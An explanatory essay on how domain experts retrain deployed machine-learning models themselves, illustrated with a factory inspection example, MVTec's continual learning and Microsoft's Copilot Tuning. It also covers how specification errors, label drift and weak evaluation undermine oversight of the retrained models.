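# Oversight of deployed models that domain experts retrain themselves

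## What happens when an operator retrains a live model

Operator retraining means letting the people who use a machine-learning model also change it. These operators, who may be nurses, factory inspectors, lawyers or analysts, know their work well but have no training in machine learning. An operator collects cases that the model got wrong, attaches the right answers and presses a button. Minutes or hours later, a changed model replaces the old one.

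For most of the technology's history, a specialist team retrained deployed models. There are good reasons to bypass that team. An inspector can tell a scratch from a reflection, which an engineer often cannot, and a request to the engineers may wait weeks. But the team also did a fair amount of checking, much of it out of habit and little of it visible to outsiders. Without the team, that checking is lost unless the software or the employer replaces it. Oversight here means whatever replaces it, including tests before release, records of changes, and the design of the operator's screen.

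### Labels, weights and test sets

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. Someone gathers examples, such as photographs of metal parts, and labels each one with the answer the model should give, "defective" or "sound". The model is a formula that turns a photograph into a score between 0 and 1 using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The system flags the part if its score is above a set threshold.

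Training is a search for weights whose scores lie close to the labels. Write *x* for a photograph, *y* for its label and *f* for the model with weights *w*. With *n* examples, training looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbol ℓ stands for a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The operator influences the expression only through the labels and the choice of photographs. Retraining repeats the search with changed or added examples. It is usually called fine-tuning when it starts from a large existing model, such as a language model.

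A model can score well on its own training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure the model's performance.

Take a factory whose camera system inspects 10,000 parts a day, of which 200 are defective. On a typical day the model in use produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
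|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The model flags 180 of the 200 defective parts, a sensitivity of 90%, and 294 of the 9,800 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 3%. Both figures are necessary because the more familiar one, overall accuracy, is close to useless here. A model that never flagged anything would classify 98% of parts correctly, compared with 96.9% for this one.

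Labelling takes time, so many tools add active learning, in which the model selects the examples a person should label next. It usually selects those nearest the threshold, where its score is least informative about the correct label. This can save a lot of work, but the resulting set of borderline cases is unrepresentative of a day's production. Anyone who later uses it as a test set will get a misleading estimate of how well the model performs in production.

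### One update, from complaint to release

Suppose the factory changes its supplier and the new parts are shinier. False alarms go up, and the operator, who has to recheck every flagged part by hand, notices within the hour.

Missed defects are much harder to notice because they never reach the recheck station. On an ordinary day, 20 of them leave with 9,506 sound parts, so an inspector checking passed parts at random would have to look at about 476, on average, to find one. A machine-learning team would have checked a random sample of passed parts before deciding what was wrong with the model, and would also have asked whether the model was at fault. MVTec (2025), a German maker of machine-vision software, lists new lighting and a change of supplier among the usual reasons inspection models stop working well. If the cause is a badly placed lamp, moving it may be enough to fix the problem.

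The operator now picks out 60 photographs of shiny parts that the model wrongly flagged and labels them "sound". A team would have had a second person label some of them independently and would have looked for what the batch lacked. The batch contains no shiny parts with defects, so a rule that passes anything shiny fits it perfectly.

The operator then presses the retrain button. The effect depends on which examples go into the average above, which the button does not show. If the original training set held 20,000 photographs and the software mixes in the 60 new ones with equal weight, they make up 0.3% of the total and may change very little. If it trains on the 60 alone, the average contains no cracked or dented part from earlier production, and nothing penalises weights that lose the ability to detect one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual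 Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) defines as a loss of ability on earlier tasks through learning a new one. A team would have chosen the mixture deliberately and probably run the training more than once, since training involves chance and the same data can give noticeably different models.

After retraining, the software displays a score, say 97%. An engineer would ask what it measures. If it is overall accuracy, a model that flags nothing would score higher, because about 98% of parts are sound. If the software measured it on the 60 photographs it had just trained on, it shows mainly that the model can memorise. Even a proper held-out test may be too small to be conclusive. A random sample of 1,000 parts contains about 20 defective ones, so missing one more lowers the measured sensitivity by five percentage points. The engineer would also want the old model's result on the same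 photographs. Microsoft, in an account of how its staff evaluate a model after every meaningful change, lists offline validation, metrics followed over time, comparison of variants and a search for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do).

Finally, the operator publishes the retrained model. A careful team would first have run it alongside the old one for a few days, while still using the old one's decisions, and checked the parts on which their results differed. It might then have switched over one production line before the others and kept the old model ready to restore.

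Many professional teams skip some of these steps under deadline, but they generally know which ones they skipped. An operator who sees a score improve after retraining has no particular reason to suspect that any steps were missing.

### Where the loop came from

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, gave a name to the idea of putting a non-specialist in this loop. Their program, Crayons, let a designer build an image classifier by painting over a picture, for instance marking some pixels as hand and others as background. Crayons trained the classifier within seconds and displayed its classifications over the image. The designer then painted corrections over any mistakes and retrained it. Fails and Olsen cared more about speed than about the strength of the learning algorithm, because fast feedback lets a person correct mistakes right away.

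That reasoning holds for Crayons, where the designer can see the whole result on the screen, but it applies poorly to a factory. No operator can check 10,000 parts after each press of the button, and the 20 that matter most are among the parts nobody looks at.

In *Power to the People* (2014), a review of the field, Saleema Amershi and colleagues contrasted the older process, in which domain experts work through a specialist and each round takes a long time, with a tight cycle of small, frequent changes. Their case studies also gave reason to study users as closely as algorithms, since users are not neutral sources of correct labels. In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Patrice Simard and colleagues argued that demand for models far exceeds the supply of people who can build them, and that better algorithms will not close that gap. They thought a discipline of teaching would, with tools that let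 subject experts build models without knowing how the learning works. They wanted this discipline to borrow from software engineering, including version control.

The argument that domain experts should build models themselves because engineers are scarce is hard to dispute, and companies now use more or less the same argument to sell tools for doing so. But a shortage of engineers doesn't show that a domain expert can also tell whether a retrained model is safe to release.

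### Retraining on the factory floor

MVTec's product is close to the running example. Its HALCON software is a standard toolkit for industrial cameras, and the version released on 12 November 2025 added a feature called Continual Learning, named after the research field concerned with teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. The company says five to ten images are typically enough to adapt a classifier. The update runs on an ordinary processor, and users don't need deep expertise in machine vision to carry it out. MVTec's *Newest features of HALCON 25.11* adds that it can run on the inspection device itself, so the photographs and the retraining can stay on the camera.

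MVTec's manual *Continual Learning* describes how to update a model. A developer first converts a trained model into an extendable one, which can then be updated repeatedly. Each update takes a set of new images, either of a new class or of one the model already has, and none of them may have been used in earlier training. Evaluation is a separate procedure that accepts several data sets at once, for example one for the original classes and one for the additions. A factory can therefore check whether the model still detects old defects, provided it has kept labelled photographs of them and someone runs the procedure.

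All of this happens through program calls, so HALCON is not itself a no-code tool. An engineer would build the application and decide what the operator's button does, including whether pressing it triggers an evaluation. MVTec also sells MERLIC, a no-code product that, according to MVTec's *AI Inspection* (2026), covers every step from taking images through training a model to live inspection.

MVTec says in a press release that the retrained network continues to recognise what it originally learned, but gives no measurements to support this. In an interview with the trade magazine inVISION, a speaker named Eckstein said that people used to add a few images to a data set and hope for an improvement, but that the resulting model could classify the new images and no longer the old ones.

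Better evidence comes from a related problem. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of real maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration while older ones stayed in production. Continual-learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration, and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40%. A gain this large makes the general approach credible. However, the data came from maintenance rather than cameras, and the study compared methods without examining the operators who would start the retraining.

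Feuerriegel starts from the premise that high-volume manufacturers often cannot keep all their historical sensor data, so a method that needs only new data appeals to them. But a factory that discards all its old images cannot check whether the method worked. It could keep a few hundred labelled photographs of old defects for this check, which would take up almost no space.

### Copilot Tuning: the operator writes the test

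Microsoft has built the same loop for office work. Its Copilot assistant sits inside programs such as Word and Teams, and customers can create agents, which are versions of Copilot set up for one repeated task. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Copilot Tuning, with early access from June (Microsoft, 2025). The intended user was an operator. An early description gave the example of an analyst in a legal department who fine-tunes a model on the firm's past briefs and templates, without code, to get an agent that drafts contracts in the house style.

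In its overview of the service, Microsoft distinguishes three kinds of tuning, which apply to context, tools and the model. Tuning context means describing the task and supplying representative examples. Tuning tools means connecting other agents or programs, for research or for checking a draft. Only model tuning changes the model's weights, and Microsoft advises customers in its FAQ to leave it until last.

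The difference between changing a model's instructions and changing its weights matters for oversight. Someone who edits a prompt changes a text that the model reads with each request. Another person can read that text, dispute it and delete a bad sentence. Retraining spreads a change over millions of values or more, and no one can point to the place where a bad behavior arose. Prompt changes can also do damage and should have their own tests, but someone who makes them is not retraining the model. Much of what companies now offer non-specialists involves changing instructions rather than weights. Microsoft describes the "skills" in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as packaged instructions. Moore (2026), in *Agents that are persistent*, gives the example of a personnel specialist who knows nothing about agent design and starts from a description of how the company takes on new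 employees.

Retraining a model's weights takes an operator little work. According to *Copilot Tuning Style Editing agent template (early access preview)*, the user selects a folder with at least 20 examples of ideal output, chooses who may have access and starts the fine-tuning. The user gets an email when it is done, then reviews the results and publishes. As Microsoft describes the process, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the system scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well.

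The scoring is the weak point because the operator whose work is being tested also supplies the material for the test. The system proposes subgoals and a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the agent's work, based on the operator's task description and examples. For summaries, according to *Copilot Tuning Document Summary agent template (early access preview)*, it also builds the benchmark from the operator's sample inputs, and the operator can add, remove or rewrite the metrics. After tuning, the results of this evaluation determine whether the new model is ready to publish. If a legal analyst forgets to mention that a contract summary must always state the termination date, the omission carries over into the examples, then into the rubric and benchmark, and an agent that leaves out termination dates gets a good mark.

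Microsoft mentions reserved test data in its description of model training for summaries. Holding examples back in this way protects against memorising, but not against a mistake that runs through all the examples. In the factory, the operator could set aside 20 of the 60 shiny parts, train on the other 40 and get a perfect result on the 20 without learning anything about cracks.

Microsoft acknowledges that the evaluation depends on the goals, data and criteria that the customer supplies, and it tells customers to choose representative data and have a person review all outputs. For a related tool, in which one language model grades another's answers, *Rubrics refinement in Copilot Studio Kit* states that the accuracy of the grading depends entirely on the rubric. If results are disappointing, Microsoft advises customers to review and adjust their goals, data and evaluation criteria, and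 to expect several rounds of this. Sometimes the criteria really are wrong, but an operator who can keep changing both the agent and the test will eventually get a passing result, even if the agent has not improved. A machine-learning team would keep some test examples that were never used to make adjustments.

The analyst tunes the model because she knows what a good summary looks like and Microsoft's engineers do not. Writing the test takes the same knowledge, but it does not have to be done by the same analyst with the same examples. A colleague who had no part in the tuning could pick 30 contracts and mark what a summary of each must contain.

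Microsoft first planned a wider preview of the service for mid-February to the end of March 2026, according to a notice that Pupuweb reposted. A later version of the notice, in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, moved the start to April and limited the preview to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. On 2 June, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a related, more ambitious service that uses reinforcement learning on a customer's own workflows and, according to the company, requires no degree in data science. It was then in private preview, with Microsoft's engineers working alongside the customer, and was due to reach Copilot Studio later. Microsoft's own personnel department reports that successful task completion there rose from 13% to 87%. Microsoft does not explain in the announcement who defined success or how many tasks there were. The department also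 describes working with the product teams "until the results were undeniable", which is not a sound way to decide when to end a trial.

Then Microsoft paused the original service. According to the notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 20 August 2026 was the last day for tuning through the existing templates, after which Microsoft would discard any unfinished run. Tuning was to return in Copilot Studio on a "skill-based architecture", as a public preview from September and for all customers from December. If "skill" has its usual Copilot Studio meaning, some of the new tuning may consist of instructions that don't change the model's weights. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether either stage has begun. During the pause, agents that customers had already fine-tuned kept running on their tuned models, but the people who had tuned them could not do so again.

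## How training examples misstate what the operator wants

The legal analyst who forgets to mention termination dates makes a specification error, which means that the labels, examples or success measure don't match what the operator wants. Training cannot correct this error because it only brings the model's scores closer to the labels. A retrained model can therefore agree with every label in the set and still not do what the operator wants.

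It is tempting to conclude that someone else should supply the labels. For many tasks that would make the gap wider.

### The person who knows the concept

An engineer can write "flag surface damage" without knowing which damage matters. Often the inspector is the only person in the building who knows. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that had this problem while building a chatbot meant to reflect good teaching practice. The developers wrote their own criteria for judging its answers, found them generic, and realised they could not supply the missing detail themselves. They eventually held workshops with teaching experts.

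*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) compared image labels from a concept's owner with labels from crowd workers. Each of 14 volunteers acted as the owner of one visual concept, such as "pie chart" or "gourmet tuna", and labelled 600 images in six batches. After each batch, the system retrained a small classifier and used active learning to choose the next images. The whole process took 24 minutes on average. Crowd workers then labelled images for the same concepts, following instructions in which the volunteer had noted the difficult cases. On the seven concepts on which an off-the-shelf model performed worst, 600 labels from the owner produced a better classifier than 3,000 from the crowd. On some easy concepts, such as hair colouring, the larger set of crowd labels produced the better classifier.

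The volunteers also labelled the test images, so the experiment measured how well each model agreed with the person who had trained it. That is a fair test for gourmet tuna, where the owner's opinion is the only standard, but less fair for a factory, where a customer's contract partly defines what counts as a defect and an inspector can be wrong about it.

Operators can convey a concept by writing rules or prompts as well as by labelling examples. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people with no programming experience each built three filters for unwanted YouTube comments, one by labelling examples, one by writing keyword rules and one by writing prompts for a 2023 version of GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each. Participants found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about what they disliked but could not put it into words.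 Yet the prompted filters caught more of the unwanted comments, with a sensitivity 0.205 higher than that of the filters trained on labels. Part of that difference may be because the labels were used to train a much simpler model than GPT-4. One participant also worried that labels don't explain why a comment is bad, so if all the bad comments happened to contain the word "Texas", the model might learn to remove any comment that mentioned Texas.

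### A class that does not match the decision

Suppose the inspector adds a class called "scratch" and labels scratched parts carefully. Of the 200 defective parts a day, 60 have a scratch on the sealing face and will leak. Another 500 parts have a scratch on the housing, which the paint shop later covers. A perfect scratch detector flags all 560, although only 60 need to leave the line. More labels won't help, because the model already detects scratches correctly. The factory needed a class such as "scratch on the sealing face", or labels that record what should happen to each part.

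One volunteer in the study by Stretcu and colleagues avoided this mistake. For the concept "stop sign", the volunteer counted only real signs in traffic, excluding drawings, stickers and posters. The volunteer had a self-driving car in mind, which should brake for a sign at a junction but not for one in an advertisement.

Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) report in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* that people without training often skip this step. They interviewed 14 non-experts who were building models for their own purposes, including an artist, a botanist and several software engineers. They also interviewed 10 machine-learning consultants, whom some of the non-experts had hired, and collected 98 survey responses from other non-experts. They counted anyone without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial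 intelligence as a non-expert.

Most of these people started with a data set they happened to have and no clear goal. Those who did have a goal tended to turn it directly into a model's input and output. The botanist wanted to detect whether plants were healthy and planned to collect the data that biologists already use. The consultants, by contrast, said that choosing the right problem was the hardest part of the job, and some spent up to two months on it. One who was hired to classify user feedback first interviewed managers at several levels about how they would use the result.

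Another consultant's rule of thumb, which would work in a factory, was that two classes are too fine if a person cannot tell them apart. The inspector could show a colleague the photographs without the parts. If the colleague can't tell which scratches are deep enough to leak, the model probably can't either, and the factory needs a different sensor more than another 500 labels.

### Only the obvious defects

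Suppose the inspector wants the model to catch hairline cracks and collects 40 photographs of cracked parts, all clearly defective. If the software trains the model on these alone, the model can fit them perfectly by flagging every part. Mixing in older photographs prevents that, but the new batch still doesn't show how to tell a crack from a harmless tool mark. If one sound part in 20 has such a mark and the retrained model starts flagging them all, the false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 8%, which sends another 490 parts a day to the recheck station.

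A consultant interviewed by Yang and colleagues had often seen clients give a model only positive examples, which the consultant called a "white list". "They just expect a white list of examples improves model performance", the consultant said.

Software can supply some of the missing negatives. Stretcu and colleagues asked their volunteers for phrases describing near misses, such as "canned tuna" for gourmet tuna. To stop the classifier from triggering too often, they also added 500,000 random images to the training data and labelled them all negative without checking them. That was reasonable because most of their concepts appeared in fewer than one image in a thousand. In the factory, 2% of parts are defective, so labelling 10,000 random parts "sound" would mislabel about 200 defective ones.

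That leaves the operator to find the borderline cases, which is difficult. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content-moderation experts and found that even they start with a vague concept and refine it by looking at borderline images. The researchers built a system that finds such images, groups them by the kind of doubt they raise and shows them to the user. The system then revises a written definition to fit the user's answers, and an existing model uses that definition as its prompt.

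Nine people without moderation experience tried it, and each also worked on a different concept by hand, using an ordinary image search. By hand, they ran about seven searches on average and often stayed with one kind of ambiguity, as did one person who kept looking for healthy food mixed with fried food. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. (The factory's model flags 474 parts, of which 180 are defective, so its precision is 38% and its F1 about 0.53.) Compared with a classifier that had only the initial description, F1 rose by 0.11 on one concept and 0.10 on the other when people used the system. When people worked by hand, it rose by 0.08 on the first and fell by 0.03 on the second. The comparison on the second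 concept is weak because the people working by hand started from 0.82 and had little room to improve, while the others started from 0.48. The more convincing result is that people had trouble finding their own borderline cases.

Active learning helps only in part. It selects cases on which the model is unsure for the expert to label, so it can miss cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) calls one cause of these errors feature blindness, which means that the classifier has no feature corresponding to the concept in question. For example, a model that has never learned to detect tiny pores in the metal may confidently classify a porous part as sound, and active learning will then never send that part to the inspector.

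### A correction that changes other cases

When the inspector labels one wrongly flagged shiny part "sound" and retrains the software, the training lowers that part's score by changing weights that also help produce every other part's score. So scores also fall for other parts with bright streaks, including some where the streak is light reflecting off the edge of a crack. The inspector sees one false alarm disappear, but the other changes are spread over 10,000 parts a day, and nobody compares the scores from before and after retraining.

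Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people try to improve a model through a series of such small decisions. Their 25 participants had all taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each received a model trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative ones, and decided, one word at a time, whether to keep each of 56 words in the model. For each word, the screen showed some reviews that used it and the model's F1 with and without it, measured on 100 further reviews. The model was retrained whenever a participant removed a word. At the end, the researchers tested it on 2,500 reviews that had not been used earlier.

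| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 reviews behind the displayed score | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the 2,500 unused reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so the experiment doesn't prove that the participants damaged their models. They worked through 56 decisions and the displayed score rose by four points, but their models showed no real improvement.

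The researchers then simulated 97,200 runs with different data, algorithms and ways of deciding, and again found no reliable benefit overall. The edits helped a little when the model had been trained on only 500 labelled texts but did harm when it had been trained on 5,000, which suggests that adjusting a model that already works fairly well may make it worse.

Intuition about single words can mislead. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews, where the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems.

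Operators usually change labels, whereas the participants in this experiment changed which words the model could use. Wu and colleagues expect that labelling more data will usually help, and suggest it as a better use of people's time. Their result is therefore weak evidence against relabelling, but better evidence against trusting a score after consulting it dozens of times. An inspector who retrains after every complaint and keeps whichever version does best on the same 100 photographs is selecting models in much the same way.

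Better tools can help the operator see beyond individual examples. For this reason, *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing ranking systems, shows individual examples and overall results side by side. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang and colleagues' system generated several rewritten definitions after each round and kept the one that best matched all the user's labels so far. A rewrite that gets the latest image right but ten earlier ones wrong is therefore unlikely to be kept. This method covers only labelled cases, and it assumes that the user's standard has not changed since the earlier labels.

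### A score good enough to stop at

Almost all the non-experts in the study by Yang and colleagues judged success only by percentage accuracy. Most considered the job finished once accuracy was "good enough", and some deployed models because it "looked good". None mentioned overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones, or considered how the model would handle data it had not seen. If accuracy was poor, they added data, and if that didn't help, they tried a more complex model.

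The consultants, by contrast, put checkpoints into the process, such as refusing to train a model if too many values were missing from the data. They checked each step with people who knew the subject, and after release they monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks. Every non-expert in the interviews believed that their own model was valid, and the non-experts trusted the results more than the consultants did. The consultants said that clients who were more involved in building a model trusted it more. If so, an operator who has just retrained a model may be the person least inclined to doubt it.

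"Good enough" can be a sensible standard. One participant built a detector for household sounds, such as the ding of a microwave, that worked well only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it. A factory that changes suppliers, however, can't assume that conditions will stay the same.

Accuracy is harder to defend. It gives missed defects and false alarms equal weight, so it can rise while the model misses more defects. It can also hide large differences between models. In the experiment with YouTube comments, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between labelling, rules and prompts, although the prompts had much higher sensitivity.

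Even a well-chosen measure is of little use on a handful of cases. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) observed eight experts in fields such as healthcare, education and law as they adjusted a language model that scores texts. Each expert checked the model by annotating three to eight examples. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will still get all eight examples right about once in 17 tries. The scoring task lasted only 35 to 40 minutes, and people may take more care with a model they depend on. But the tool let the experts stop after so few examples, and they could do the same under most deadlines.

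Yang and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not test the models. Their study is good evidence of how non-experts decide that a model is ready, but it can't show how often the decision was wrong.

### Builders who cannot program

That study may also not apply well to operators because most of its non-experts were software engineers by training, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program at all. Many built their models by adapting published code that already included sensible ways of preparing data and evaluating results. A nurse with a no-code tool gets whatever checks the vendor has built in. She may also have checking habits that programmers lack, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change.

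*Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications* (Feng and McDonald, 2023) is closer to no-code work. The researchers gave 27 designers and user researchers Google's Teachable Machine, in which the user drags images into classes and presses a button to train. After spending 90 minutes designing an app around their own classifier, the participants could connect the model's abilities and data to users' needs and foresee some of the ethical risks. This supports letting people handle models directly. However, the researchers were studying the participants' understanding, and nobody was going to rely on the prototype models.

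Language models have since made it much easier to train a model without technical skills. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, a 2025 comparison of natural-language and conventional tools, describes a business analyst who tried for 18 minutes to set up an image classifier with conventional tools and failed. Using a language model, the analyst typed "I want to classify product images into categories" and had a working classifier in six minutes. In that request, the analyst didn't say what the categories were for or which mistakes would be expensive.

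An assistant also doesn't reliably make up for missing knowledge. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave eight novice machine-learning engineers a faulty training script and let them use ChatGPT freely. The participants sometimes led the assistant and sometimes followed it. According to the paper, earlier studies had found that novices have trouble writing effective prompts and checking the answers. Today's assistants are far stronger and would probably find the faults in the script, but they still can't know which scratches leak unless someone tells them.

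### Writing the test cases first

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy, test-driven machine teaching, based on the programming practice of writing a test before the code that has to pass it. The operator first chooses examples that show what the model should do. The tool checks them for gaps and warns, for instance, if every case is positive. It then suggests suitable algorithms and, after training, shows the model's answer for each chosen case, so the operator doesn't have to judge the model by a percentage alone. If some answers are wrong, the tool suggests what to try next.

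In the factory, the inspector would have to pick these cases before collecting any photographs for retraining. A sensible selection might include a faint crack, a tool mark, a shiny part with a dent and a housing scratch that the paint will cover. Choosing that scratch would force the inspector to decide whether the class should be "scratch" at all. The method also uses the inspector's skill at judging particular parts.

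The paper describes a design without evaluating it, so whether operators would choose good cases is unknown. A tool can flag a selection that contains no sound parts, but not one that lacks a defect nobody has thought of. Some cases should therefore come from sources other than the inspector's memory. Parts that customers returned are an obvious source, since each has a defect that got past both the model and the people checking it.

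## How the meaning of a label shifts between people and over time

Whoever picks the test cases also has to label them, and an inspector who calls a faint mark "defective" in March may call the same mark "sound" in May. Label drift is a change, over time or between people, in what a label means to those who apply it. (Some authors use the term for a change in how common each class is.)

An expert's idea of what counts as a defect can change during labelling, and two experts can have different ideas from the start. An organisation can also change its standard and leave the old labels in the training set. In each case, similar photographs end up with opposite labels, and nothing in the training set shows which label is current. Training works poorly on such data because, as Simard and colleagues point out in *Machine Teaching*, traditional machine learning assumes that the concept is fixed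 and that the labels define it.

### The same expert, a month later

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of the class they are labelling for, such as spam or travel-related web pages. In one of their experiments, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reports in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* that the experts gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time on average, so each changed about 37 of the 200 labels on average.

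Some of those changes were probably slips. To check whether a person's standard had moved, the researchers used a test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. If 18 pages go from "yes" to "no" and 19 go the other way, the standard has probably stayed the same, but if the split is 33 to 4, it has moved. The imbalance was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

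The researchers' remedy was structured labelling. Someone sorting pictures of cats with an ordinary tool has two piles, "cat" and "not cat". A poster of a cat has to go in one of them, and the tool keeps no record of why. Structured labelling lets the person make groups within each pile and tag them, for instance "cat poster" or "lions". The person can move, merge or split these groups at any time, so someone who changes their mind about posters can relabel them all at once. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item. People using these tools revised their labels more often than with ordinary labelling and preferred the experience. Their labels were also more consistent, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

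Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found similar instability in *Consistency is Key*. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 short texts for four language tasks, then repeated the work two weeks later and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier labellers disagreed, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary texts. They also searched an archive of more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how well people reproduced their own labels.

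In a much smaller study, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. A study of one reader and three myths is weak evidence about factories. But if inspectors behave the same way, they will keep noticing the same scratches while changing what they call them, and an eyesight test will not detect the change.

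Some changes in labelling are improvements. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to label dialogues for techniques of social influence. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The psychologists and communication experts found more techniques the second time (2.29 per dialogue, up from 2.06), while the teachers, parents and teenagers found slightly fewer. The researchers suggest that practice had made the experts more competent. This is plausible, but there were no correct answers to check against, and agreement between annotators hardly rose, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A factory likewise couldn't tell from the labels alone whether a change in an inspector's labelling was an improvement.

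### Measuring agreement between people

The percentage of cases on which two people agree is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two inspectors who each called 2% of parts defective at random, without looking, would agree on about 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two inspectors label the same 100 borderline parts:

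| | Second inspector: defective | Second inspector: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector: defective | 20 | 10 |
| First inspector: sound | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 parts, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each calls 30% of the parts defective, so by chance they would both say "defective" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of parts and both say "sound" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

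Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more people and counts the pairs who agree. If two of three inspectors call a part defective and one calls it sound, one of the three pairs agrees, so the part scores one third. Suppose all three agree on seven parts out of ten and split two to one on the rest. Then *p*ₒ is (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.80. If 12 of their 30 labels are "defective", *p*ₑ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and kappa is about 0.58.

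Counting how often each person uses each label reveals who is stricter, which kappa does not show. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. A factory could see a similar jump when a new inspector takes over a shift, and if that inspector also retrains the model, it will soon apply the new standard on every shift.

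### Eleven consultants and their models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, examined how disagreement among experts carries over to the models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently graded the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each case consisted of six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another data set, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died within the hour.

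Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so even the best-matched pair agreed less than the two inspectors above. Fleiss's kappa for all 11 models was 0.236. It was lower for patients about to leave (0.174) than for those about to die (0.267), but the consultants had used grade E so rarely that the 0.267 is not very reliable.

Each model gave E grades about as often as its consultant had. One consultant graded 10% of the cases E, and the resulting model gave an E to 11.2% of the outside records. Another graded 1.7% of the cases E, and that model gave an E to 1.5%. Both models reproduced their own consultant's grades comparatively well, so neither consultant would have had much reason to think anything was wrong. A hospital that chooses which clinician retrains a model is also choosing whose standard the model will apply.

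Sixty cases are very few for learning five grades, which probably explains some of the disagreement between models. The researchers got comparable results with other algorithms, so the choice of algorithm is an unlikely cause, but the small sample could still be one.

A majority vote of all the experts is a common way to settle such differences, but it worked badly here. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254 on the outside records. F1 rose to 0.438 when the researchers took the vote only among consultants whose own models had reproduced their grades well. Grades that are easy to learn can still be wrong, since a crude rule is also easy to learn, but the researchers measured F1 against what happened to the patients, which makes the improvement harder to dismiss.

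Scattered mistakes do less harm than a consistent difference in standards. In *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar*, a model trained on physicians' labels was sometimes closer to the true values than the physicians were. The paper attributes this to the large amount of training data, which reduced the effect of the errors. More data helps most when the errors go in both directions. If a consultant always grades leniently, more of their labels only make the model more reliably lenient.

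### Criteria that form during grading

An operator may not have a settled standard until they have model output to judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who build products with language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, a tool that turns a user's criteria and grades into automatic checks. The suggested task was to check a model that picked out up to three well-known names from a tweet. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

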